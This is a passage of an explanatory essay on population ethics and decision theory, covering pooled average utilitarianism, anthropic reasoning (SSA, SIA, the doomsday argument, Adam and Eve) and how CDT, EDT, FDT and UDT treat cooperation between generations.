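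The planner's choice also depends on when she takes the average. Before the toss, with ten agents at 8 in Heads, her best plan is to add nobody in Tails. If the coin lands tails and she drops Heads from the pool, adding the ten in Tails raises the average from 4 to 4.5, so she abandons her plan. If she keeps Heads in the pool, she follows the plan, but the average she is raising includes people who never lived. Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about whether to pay after losing a coin toss because of what one would have received after winning, has a similar structure but also involves a predictor.

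### One number from the other branch

The agent in Tails doesn't need a full description of Heads. A short derivation shows that a single number is enough.

Let *T* be a policy's expected total and *N* its expected number of agents, so that its pooled average is *T*/*N*. Write λ for the highest pooled average that any available policy can reach. Then for every policy with *N* above zero:

- *T*/*N* ≤ λ
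- *T* − λ*N* ≤ 0

Multiplying the first line by *N* and rearranging gives the second. *T* − λ*N* is 0 for a policy whose pooled average is λ, and negative for any other policy. So the policies with the highest pooled average are the ones that maximise *T* − λ*N*.

This is the expected total with a critical level of λ, and it is the same number that the planner had to find when she used the year-by-year recursion to compute the best pooled average. Unlike the ratio, *T* − λ*N* is a sum with a separate part for each future. Once λ is known, the agent in Tails can work out her part alone. Adding *n* people with an average utility of *u*, in a future with probability *p*, changes the sum by

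*p* × *n* × (*u* − λ).

She should add them if *u* is greater than λ. When Heads has ten agents at 8, λ is 6, so she shouldn't add people at 5. When Heads has ten agents at 2, λ is about 3.67, so she should.

λ works like a price. Whoever creates an agent has to pay λ units of utility for the place that the agent takes up in the denominator, and the price is the same in every future. A choice that leaves the expected number of agents unchanged costs nothing in this sense, so it is independent of the other branch. If the agent in Tails could raise her ten people from 4 to 5 instead of adding new ones, she should do so whatever happens in Heads. The pooled average therefore links futures only through decisions that affect how many agents there will be.

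For those decisions, λ summarizes everything relevant about the other branch, including what people there decide. Suppose the planner first expects the people in Heads to look after their wells and live at 8, but later expects them to neglect the wells and live at 2. λ falls from 6 to 3.67, and adding ten people in Tails becomes an improvement instead of a mistake. The neglect has no causal effect on Tails, because it never happens if Tails comes about.

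λ is difficult to find because it depends on the best policy, which the planner is still looking for. She can again start with a guess and correct it. Suppose there are ten agents at 8 in Heads and she guesses that λ is 4. Adding people at 5 then looks worthwhile, but a policy of adding them has a pooled average of 5.67. When she uses 5.67 as her next guess, adding them looks wrong. A policy of not adding them has a pooled average of 6, and when she tries 6, not adding them still looks right. In a real case, each step would require her to know how many people live in every future and how well they live, so the agent in Tails could hardly find λ by herself.

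### When most people are out of reach

Such links matter less when most of the people in the average are beyond anyone's influence. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected "background" population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level total, whose critical level is the average welfare of the background. Suppose the background has *Z* people with average welfare *c*. Adding *n* people with average welfare *u* changes the overall average by

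*n* × (*u* − *c*) / (*n* + *Z*).

If *Z* is far larger than any group being considered, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The options then rank by *n* × (*u* − *c*), which is a sum.

They also give a formula for how large the background has to be. In McMahan's example, where the background has a utility of 1, the larger group becomes the better choice once there are 12,821 unaffected people. The planner had 10,000, so about three thousand historical records would have been enough to change her mind, rather than a million.

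The actual background is enormous if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, while fewer than 10^10 people are alive today. If each animal is weighted by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, the total falls to about 10^13. Future people can also belong to the background, even if the planner's choice determines who they are, as long as it doesn't change how many of them there are at each level of welfare.

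A background of that size changes what an average utilitarian should do about human extinction. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a present generation of 10^10 people with welfare 1 and an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people with welfare 2 from existing. With no background, reducing the probability of the catastrophe by one in a billion is worth a sacrifice of about two billionths of a unit of welfare per present person. With a background of 10^20 unaffected individuals whose average welfare is 0, the same reduction is worth about 0.02 units per present person, or 2% of their welfare, which is almost exactly what a total view would recommend.

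The result removes much of the problem of links between decisions. No ordinary choice can noticeably change the average of 10^20 lives, so each agent can treat the critical level as fixed and ignore what other agents decide. Removing the conflict between A and B takes only one more person with welfare 0 who lives on into B's time. B will then create the three people whatever A does, so A no longer has a reason to create the person at −1. Similarly, if nearly all possible agents are beyond the influence of people in Tails, nothing those people do will change λ much.

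But the critical level still depends on people and animals whom nobody can affect, so the Egyptology objection still applies, and now involves many more beings. If the background consists mostly of small wild animals, Tarsney and Thomas expect its average welfare to be close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything. Whether to have a child would then depend on how well wild animals or aliens live. Many small decisions can also together move an average that none of them could move alone, so a planner who sets a rule for every couple in every generation can't treat the couples' children as background.

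Not all non-separable views become additive in this way. Tarsney and Thomas examine a rule that, like Asheim and Zuber's, gives people less weight the higher they rank in welfare. Suppose the weight falls by 1% per place and there are already 2,000 people at welfare level 100. Adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks so high that her welfare hardly counts. The rule becomes more extreme as the background population grows.

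Someone could also manipulate the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans could breed vast numbers of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us proof. Our critical level would fall towards zero, and we would start to maximise total welfare, as they wanted. We couldn't do the same to them, because their ranking doesn't depend on who lives here. The 2020 version adds that the trick would probably fail if the universe already contained a very large background population, since even an enormous breeding programme would barely change the average.

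These results assume causal decision theory, under which anyone an agent can't causally affect counts as background. This assumption appears only in a footnote to the 2020 version. If an agent's choice is also evidence about what similar agents elsewhere are choosing, she can no longer treat the number of people those agents create as fixed. Tarsney and Thomas leave open how to identify the background in that case.

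### Why anyone would accept the links

Separability has problems too. Given some further assumptions, a separable view has to add up a value for each life, and Tarsney and Thomas explain that every such sum has one of two unwelcome results if it measures each life's value with a single number. If the critical level is zero or lower, then for any population with excellent lives there is a better, far larger one in which every life is barely worth living, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level is positive, then for any population of miserable lives there is a worse one in which everybody's life is worth living.

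Averages avoid both results when one compares whole populations, which is a large part of their appeal. But a version of either can arise when one asks what to add to an existing population, depending on that population's size and welfare. If ten people have welfare 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. Tarsney and colleagues use this case to show that averaging can rank creating a miserable life above creating two that are worth living. If the existing population is large and has welfare zero, adding a sufficiently large group of barely worthwhile lives raises the average more than adding a smaller group of excellent ones.

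Equality is a better reason to give up separability. Whether a new person makes a society more or less equal depends on how well the others are doing, so anyone who cares about inequality has to consider people the choice doesn't affect. Tarsney and colleagues, who reject Grill's view, accept that this can be reasonable. Perhaps one shouldn't create someone with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than everyone else in her community. McMahan similarly accepted that inequality between a child and its contemporaries could matter, but thought that inequality between people now and in the remote past hardly mattered.

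Grill's own reason is that the number of future people doesn't seem important, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and humanity continues. Many people share this intuition. It also fits a view on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows. That view isn't separable either, because the value of one more life depends on how many others there are.

These arguments support some links much better than others. Concern about inequality gives a planner reason to consider people who live together or deal with one another, and Grill's intuition is about how many people there are at a time within one future. Neither gives her a reason to make adding people in Tails depend on the lives in Heads, because the two groups can never exist in the same future. The best argument for the pooled average is still Thomas's, that the value of a prospect for someone is exactly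 its value for her given that she exists. Anyone who accepts that argument and applies it to whole populations from behind the veil of ignorance has to accept λ as well.

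## Beliefs that shift with the decision

The pooled average makes the value of a choice depend on people whom the choice can't affect. Averaging over agents can affect beliefs in a similar way. A planner who adds up welfare without dividing by the number of people may still reason as if she were randomly chosen from everyone who will ever have lived. Her estimate of the chance of a drought can then depend on how many people later decisions would create.

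### The doomsday argument

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were randomly selected from all actual past, present and future observers in her reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings.

The best-known use of SSA is the doomsday argument. The philosopher Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, puts the number of humans born before you at about 60 billion, which makes you roughly the 60 billionth. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. After considering asteroids, wars and other dangers, you give the smaller number a probability of 5%. Under SSA, your chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total, so your actual rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion. Bayes's theorem then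 gives the smaller total a probability of

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1000) ≈ 0.98.

The probability of an early end has gone from 5% to 98%, although you have learned nothing about asteroids or wars. (Strictly, the argument is about numbers of people, so humanity could also last a very long time with a small population.)

Bostrom defends SSA with simpler cases. In one, a hundred prisoners are each in a separate cell, and ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who can't see the outside of her cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win.

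In a second case, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100, and on tails it stops. Before you know which cell you are in, you think heads and tails equally likely. Then you learn you are in cell 1, which had a 100% chance on tails and a 1% chance on heads. Your probability for tails rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

The second case has the same structure as the doomsday argument. It is much less obvious than the first because the number of people depends on the coin. Bostrom also gives a scientific reason for SSA. If the universe is large enough, somebody makes every possible observation, including mistaken ones. A theory with the wrong strength of gravity would still predict that somebody measures the value we measure. To count our measurements against that theory, we have to ask what fraction of observers would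 get our result and treat ourselves as typical.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom then shows how strange SSA can be with the example of Adam and Eve, the first two people, who know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions, which SSA makes extremely improbable, whereas if she doesn't, they were certain to be the first two. So even if the probability of pregnancy would ordinarily be one half, under SSA Eve should put it at about one in a billion.

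In the next case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose such a deer ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and two billion people will live if they have a child.

| | Ordinary probability | Chance of being one of the first two people |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, no child | 0.0001 | 1 |
| No deer, child | 0.9999 | 2 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.000000001 |

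The probability of the deer, given that Adam is one of the first two people, is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999.

Adam can therefore rest, 99.999% sure that a deer will appear. He could even plan on a deer every morning for ten days, but to make that likely he would have to commit to having about 10^40 descendants if the deer didn't come.

Bostrom's later case, UN++, is one that people might conceivably bring about. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government learns of several possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of damaging human settlements. It resolves to build enough space colonies after each burst that happens to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived. If the factor is 1,000, the probability that a given burst does not happen rises from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000), or about 99%.

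In all these cases, a present belief about a natural event depends on what people will do afterwards, because one treats oneself as a random member of a group whose size is still undecided. The colonies don't affect the earlier gamma rays, and the government isn't reacting to a forecast of what its successors will do.

### Has Adam any power over the deer?

Bostrom denies that he has. Adam has good reason to predict a deer, given what he knows, but it doesn't follow that a deer would come. An intelligent onlooker outside the reference class who knew every other fact Adam knows would still give the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing.

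To decide what would have happened if Adam had tried his plan, Bostrom uses a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. We imagine the world most like ours in which Adam forms the intention, with the same laws and the same history up to that morning. The deer in that world are wherever they were anyway, so none turns up. We can say this with confidence because we exist, and so know that Adam had descendants. Adam can't be as confident, because he doesn't know that we will exist. His intention is evidence for him that a deer will come, but it doesn't make one come.

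This refutes the charge that SSA gives Adam magical powers, but it doesn't make his prediction any more reasonable. An evidential decision theorist would still advise Adam to form the intention, even though it is only a sign of the deer, because the probability of the deer given the intention is 99.999%. Bostrom notes that non-causal theories would likewise recommend the UN++ plan if the gamma-ray bursts are bad enough, while causal decision theory would reject it as long as nobody thinks the government influences them.

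Bostrom's answer to the remaining oddness is that any method of probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in unusual circumstances. Ten of the hundred prisoners lose their bets too, and we don't blame SSA for that. But SSA would mislead nearly all first couples, not just a minority. If many couples, each alone in its own possible world, all carried out the plan, the deer would appear for about 1 couple in 10,000, and the rest would have been almost certain of something false.

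If those couples all lived in one universe and belonged to one reference class, then under SSA each should assign a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to seeing a deer, because nearly all the first couples in that universe would see none. So Adam's confidence depends on whether the couples who see no deer are actual or merely possible, which seems irrelevant to whether a deer will appear. Bostrom makes a related point about the doomsday argument, which fails on its own terms if there are many alien civilisations.

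In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) objects more directly that Adam shouldn't have been so confident in the first place, rather than that he might be unlucky. A theory on which people who feel lucky should expect heads would be wrong for the same reason. Adelstein argues that a past event can explain the evidence we have today but a future event can't, so the probability of a future event shouldn't depend on how many people it would lead to.

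Another defence, which Adelstein takes from Milan Ćirković, is that Adam should doubt that he will go through with the plan. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the couple will lose their nerve and have no child even if no deer comes. That possibility also leaves them the only two people, and it is about a hundred times more likely than the deer. Adam should then give the deer only about a 1% chance and be 99% sure that he and Eve will change their minds.

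This makes the case less magical but more relevant to a planner. If she accepts SSA, she should expect later generations to decide against having many children or settling other planets, however keen they seem, merely because she lives before them. Adelstein finds it just as odd that someone's expectations about her own future acts should depend on how many descendants those acts would produce. He also describes a case that involves no decision, in which a device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If survival would multiply the number of people by 1,000, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%.

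Bostrom's 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* includes a version of these cases in the chapter *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. There he adds that anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that she will ever be in UN++'s position. He still finds the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive", and unpleasant enough that he looks for a different theory.

### A narrower reference class

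In the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom divides observers into "observer-moments", short stretches of a person's experience. Different moments may then have different reference classes. He returns to the machine, which now creates one black-bearded man if the coin lands tails, and one black-bearded man and one white-bearded man if it lands heads. The men spend an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where each can see his own beard.

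If all the moments are in one class, a man who sees a black beard should give tails a probability of 2/3, because moments of seeing a black beard make up half of all moments if the coin lands tails and a quarter if it lands heads. But if the moments of seeing a black beard form their own class, everyone in that class sees the same thing whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Similarly, if Adam's class leaves out his possible descendants, he has no reason to expect a deer, and the doomsday argument no longer works.

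Bostrom doesn't think the reference class can shrink to moments that feel exactly alike. Suppose that most observers in a vast universe measure the same value for gravity as we do if one theory is true, but only a deluded few do if another is true. If the class included only moments that feel exactly like ours, everyone in it would measure our value under both theories, so our measurements couldn't favour the first. The class must therefore be wide enough for such measurements to count as evidence, but narrow enough to avoid the strange conclusions about Adam. Bostrom accepts that reasonable people may draw it differently.

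The men's beliefs also raise a problem of time consistency. In the dark, each man thinks the probability of tails is 2/3 if his beard is black. When he sees that it is black, he thinks the probability is 1/2. Bostrom replies that the man has stopped being someone in the dark as well as gaining a fact, so his earlier conditional belief doesn't bind him. Even if that is right, a bookmaker could still profit. In the dark, she could sell each man a ticket for 65p that pays £1 on tails, with a refund if his beard is white. When the light comes on, she could buy the ticket back from a man with a black beard for 55p. He would think each trade was fair or better when he made it, but he would lose 10p for certain.

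Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of selecting that person from the class. Suppose Alice starts with no idea what share of the combined population of Wales and the United States is Welsh. If she then learns only that she was born in Wales, her probability that Wales has the larger population should rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Brewer and colleagues show that enlarging the class to the United Kingdom and North America only splits one unknown proportion in the formula into the product of two.

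Their method doesn't solve Adam's problem. The people born so far are the same under both of Bostrom's doomsday hypotheses, so the first factor is equal and the second is a thousand times smaller for the hypothesis with the larger total, as under SSA. A reference class that excludes future people would presumably be too small for a question about how many there will be.

### Counting possible observers

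The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the effect without changing the reference class. Under SIA, an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability of their world. Her existence is then evidence for worlds with more observers.

In the doomsday argument, SIA first makes 200 trillion humans a thousand times more probable relative to 200 billion. Being the 60 billionth human then makes it a thousand times less probable, and the result is the original 5% for the smaller total. The general rule is simple. Let p(f) be the ordinary probability of a future, N(f) the number of observers in it, and k(f) the number of those who have exactly your evidence. The two assumptions weight the future as follows:

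- SSA: p(f) × k(f) / N(f)
- SIA: p(f) × k(f)

For Adam and Eve, k(f) is 2 whether or not the deer comes, so under SIA the chance that it comes stays at 1 in 10,000. More generally, people born after you don't have your evidence, so the number of them a later decision would create doesn't affect your beliefs.

But SIA has an awkward result of its own, which Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA implies that the second theory is about a trillion times more likely.

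Adelstein accepts that the second theory should start far ahead. A world with more people is more likely to contain any particular one of them, and he compares this reasoning with inferring from present evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, and even modest doubt lets evidence overcome the second theory's head start. A philosopher who is 90% sure of SIA, and would otherwise consider the theories equally likely, gives the second about 95%. If the experiment then favours the first by a thousand to one, she should be about 98% sure of the first.

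SSA can lead to presumptuous conclusions too. In Adelstein's example, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived before us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them they must be wrong, because we would then be surprisingly late in the order of human births. Under either assumption, then, a philosopher may overrule scientists on some scientific questions. For decisions about the future, though, SIA has a clear advantage because it lets a planner estimate the chance of a drought without first asking how many people would be born after it.

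### The same two averages again

SSA and SIA correspond exactly to two of the formulas for averaging welfare. Suppose someone behind a veil of ignorance doesn't know which possible agent she is, and wants to know her expected utility. Under SSA, she first divides the probability among the futures and then divides each future's share equally among the people in it. Each agent in future *f* gets a weight of p(f) / N(f). Adding up everyone's utility with these weights gives

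Σ p(f) / N(f) × U(f),

which is the expected average. Under SIA, each agent gets a weight proportional to p(f), and dividing by the sum of all the weights, Σ p(f) × N(f), makes them add up to 1. Her expected utility is then

Σ p(f) × U(f) / Σ p(f) × N(f),

which is the pooled average.

In Expand, a crowded future of 100 agents with utility 4 and a sparse future of 10 agents with utility 10 are equally likely. SSA gives each agent in the crowded future a weight of 1/200 and each agent in the sparse one 1/20, so the expected utility is 400/200 + 100/20 = 7. SIA gives all 110 agents the same weight, so the expected utility is again the pooled average of about 4.55.

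Each average also fails in the same case as its corresponding anthropic assumption. In an empty future, SSA has no one to draw from and the expected average divides by zero. SIA and the pooled average both break down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

But a planner who averages welfare doesn't have to hold the matching beliefs. She can rank options by expected average welfare and still assign the deer its ordinary probability of appearing. The identity applies to someone who doesn't yet know who she is, whereas Adam's strange confidence comes from learning that he is early.

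### Asking what to do instead

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) proposes to set aside which probabilities are right and ask only which decision is right. Its main example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday after a fair coin toss whose result she doesn't know. She wakes on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 and SIA gives it 1/3.

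Now suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? Her two selves on tails are in identical situations and will decide alike, so Armstrong treats their decisions as linked. He uses only the ordinary probabilities of the coin and works out which price she would have wanted on Sunday. If the price is *x* pounds and she adds up the gains of all her waking selves, buying is worth

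1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she averages over her waking selves instead, buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

and she should pay no more than 50p. The total utilitarian thus bets as if she accepted SIA, and the average utilitarian as if she accepted SSA. The pooled average gives 2/3 as well, because buying coupons doesn't change the expected number of agents, and it then ranks options as the total does.

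The price an agent will pay depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs. An agent who wants the highest total pays up to £2/3 if she accepts SIA and uses causal decision theory, or if she accepts SSA and uses evidential decision theory. If she combined SIA with evidential decision theory, she would pay up to 80p, because she would count the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the linked purchase.

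Armstrong also finds a counterpart to SSA's reference class, namely the people whose welfare Beauty cares about. If the average includes other people whom the coin doesn't affect, she should pay up to about 57p with one such person, about 65p with ten, and almost 67p with very many. This is the same effect that makes an average behave like a sum when the background population is large. Under SSA it was puzzling who belongs in the reference class, but Beauty can at least be expected to have a view on whose welfare she cares about.

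If the presumptuous philosopher is a total utilitarian, he should bet on the more populous universe at enormous odds, because it has vastly more copies of him to collect the winnings. If he is selfish, in the sense that he would value whichever copy existed, he should bet at even odds. Armstrong notes that selfishness can also mean that the philosopher is indifferent to worlds where an identical copy exists but he himself doesn't, and that his bets then follow SIA again.

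The doomsday argument can also be framed as a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event X happens that ensures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event Y happens. Each event has a probability of 1/2. With Bostrom's population figures, an average utilitarian values the second coupon about 500 times as highly as the first. This is because the first coupon pays out only when there are 200 trillion people to average over, so the pound hardly raises the average, and not because she thinks survival is unlikely. In *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong attributes the effect entirely to these preferences, not to anthropic reasoning.

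UN++ changes in a similar way. Suppose a gamma-ray burst would lower ten people's utility from 10 to 4. If the government then creates 990 people at 10, the average is 9.94 instead of 4. The plan doesn't make the burst less likely, but an average utilitarian may still adopt it because the new people dilute the harm. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the average.

Armstrong's method depends on the linked decisions, and a causal decision theorist may object that Monday's purchase doesn't cause Tuesday's. He answers that such an agent would still want her future copies to decide this way. He proposes that agents who aren't identical accept any link that comes true if they all believe it. For example, two agents may decide alike because they believe they will. If two similar agents believe they will decide differently, they will probably both be wrong. He doesn't claim that rationality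 requires this, and he leaves open how different agents should divide the gains.

### Could she be the prediction?

Causal decision theorists can also change what an agent believes about where she is. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might forecast her choice by simulating her, and she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that if she thinks the two equally likely, purely causal reasoning favours taking one box. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box is therefore 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

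Cooper and colleagues compare the choices of causal decision theory with the policy that has the highest expected utility in advance, given everything that varies with the agent's policy. (Whether one ought to follow that policy is a separate question.) Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already covered the case in which everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her. In that case, a causal decision theorist whose beliefs follow SIA can always accept the best policy, in the sense that if she expects to follow it, no single act looks better to her.

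The 2024 paper extends this to predictors and similar people who track the agent imperfectly. In one example, the police have caught two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, robbing a bank. Theodora must decide twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, who gains 2 by defecting whatever Theodora does. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then, with a probability of 5/6, done what most of the simulations did. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should think there is a 6/7 chance that she is a simulation.

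Her best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and a causal decision theorist with these beliefs can accept it. But she can also accept always defecting, or cooperating with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. Once she expects to follow any of these three policies, no single act looks better to her than following it. Causal reasoning therefore permits the best policy but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it.

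The general theorem does not require actual simulations. It requires the other agents' probabilities of acting to be differentiable functions of hers. Her credence in being a given agent is then proportional to how often that agent is expected to act, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that agent responds to small changes in her policy. If the functions are continuous but not differentiable, a series of simulation models can still approximate them, and some acceptable policies in those models approach the best policy. The agents must also randomise independently each time they act.

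The method can fail when the relation is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, no reasonable set of beliefs makes the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. Her beliefs are reasonable in their sense if she gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

Even where the theorem applies, the beliefs it involves are hard to accept as beliefs. If a predictor relies on a questionnaire, there is no simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything that reliably acts as she does, whatever it is made of. A causal decision theorist may reply that an agent should work out where she is before deciding what to do, and that the weights in these beliefs are chosen to produce the right decision.

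## What the decision theories recommend

Ten generations farm a valley, one after another. Each can use its whole harvest or save part of it for the next. A generation that saves loses 1, and its successor gains 3, perhaps because the grain serves as seed. Suppose each generation cares only about itself. If all ten save, the first ends up with −1 and every later one with 3 − 1 = 2. If none save, they all end up with 0.

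No generation can affect what its predecessor did. Whether a generation has any reason to save depends on its decision theory and, under one of the theories, on whether it can look inside the granary before deciding.

### The chain under each theory

All four main theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. They differ in what she supposes when she works out the probabilities:

- EDT: she performs the act. Every belief for which the act is evidence changes.
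- CDT: somebody sets her act from outside. Only the effects of the act change.
- FDT: her decision procedure gives this output. Everything that depends on the output changes, including the choices of others who run the same procedure and the forecasts of anyone who models it.
- UDT: she follows a particular policy in every situation she might face. She works out the probabilities before she has observed anything.

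| | Granary closed | Granary open |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Spend | Spend |
| EDT | Save if the correlation is strong enough | Spend |
| FDT | Save if the generations run the same procedure | Save if the generations run the same procedure |
| UDT | Save | Save |

Let *q* be the probability that the previous generation saved. Under CDT, saving is worth 3*q* − 1 and spending is worth 3*q*, so the generation spends regardless of the value of *q*. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls the possibilities that receive such fixed probabilities "dependency hypotheses". Each one specifies how the things an agent cares about might depend on what she does.

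Under EDT, let *s* be the probability that the predecessor saved given that this generation saves, and *t* the probability that the predecessor saved given that this generation spends. Saving is worth 3*s* − 1 and spending is worth 3*t*, so the generation saves if *s* − *t* is more than 1/3, which is the loss from saving divided by the gain from the predecessor's saving. With *s* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.3, for example, saving is worth 1.4 and spending 0.9. Sjölander derives a condition of the same form for Newcomb's problem, where the difference between the two probabilities must exceed the small prize divided by the large one.

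If the granary is open, the generation already knows what its predecessor did, so its own choice is no longer evidence about that. Then *s* equals *t*, and it spends. Evidential generations who would all have saved with the granary closed therefore all spend with it open, and get 0 instead of 2. Before looking, they would give up some of their payoff to keep it closed. Yudkowsky and Soares count this willingness to sacrifice payoff for ignorance against EDT.

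A generation that follows FDT asks what would happen if its procedure recommended saving. If its predecessor ran the same procedure, the predecessor saved too, and saving is worth 2 rather than 0. If the predecessor followed an unrelated custom, the generation gains nothing by saving, so it spends. Opening the granary before deciding doesn't change what FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem even when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Similarly, a generation that sees a full granary reasons that if its procedure recommended spending in that situation, its predecessor would have spent too and the granary would now be empty.

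UDT goes a step further back. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that first works out the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It picks the best mapping, and when an input arrives it simply looks up the answer. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post on LessWrong, puts the idea more vividly: until you learn which of your copies you are, you are all of them at once. (According to *Anthropic decision theory*, the method that put a price on Sleeping Beauty's coupons is the anthropic version of UDT and FDT.)

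If the agent gives equal weight to being each of the ten generations, always saving is worth (9 × 2 − 1)/10 = 1.7. "Save unless your predecessor spent" is worth the same as long as every generation saves. If one generation fails to save, no later generation saves either, whereas under "always save" the next generation loses 3 and later ones lose nothing.

The first generation is an awkward case because it benefits from the policy only in the sense that, before it knew its place in the line, it might have been one of the others. If it already knows it is first when it begins to reason, no policy gives it anything in return, so it spends.

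### Caring about later generations

Now suppose that a generation cares as much about everyone who comes after it as about itself. Saving gives up 1 and produces 3, a net gain of 2. The generation therefore saves under every theory, though the theories still differ on how much is at stake.

Under CDT the generation counts the effects of its choice, including the example it sets for later generations. If each generation that saves makes the next one 20 percentage points more likely to save, its own saving is worth about 2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 2.5. Under EDT it also counts later choices that resemble its own for other reasons, such as a similar upbringing. If the valley will have a hundred more generations, and saving is evidence that each one is a further 5 points more likely to save, this adds 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10. Under FDT the generation adds 2 for each later generation that will save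 because both run the same procedure, and nothing for similarities that come only from upbringing.

In this example the correlations can't change the decision, because each correlated choice is itself worth 2. They can when the benefit requires many people to act together. Suppose an aquifer will become drinkable only if ten generations in a row stop dumping waste in it, and nobody can test the water before then. Stopping costs each generation 1, and clean water is worth 100 in total. The first generation thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the next nine will all stop. Under CDT, stopping is worth 0.005 × 100 − 1 = −0.5, so the first generation keeps dumping.

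But if the generations think alike, one generation's decision to stop is evidence about whether the others stop. Suppose that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that the other nine do too. Stopping then has an expected benefit of 20, against a loss of 1 to itself and at most 9 to the others, so it should stop under EDT. It should also stop under FDT if the decisions are linked by a shared procedure.

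Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If everyone knows that they all follow CDT, they stay at home unless each is already convinced that the others will vote. At the aquifer, though, a tradition or treaty would need only to raise the chance of success above 1% to give the first generation an ordinary causal reason to stop.

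### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who isn't sure which theory is right may not have to settle the question before acting. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should usually do what EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

In the main case, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast that the agent would take only box B. Otherwise, it is empty. Under EDT, taking only box B saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking only box B.

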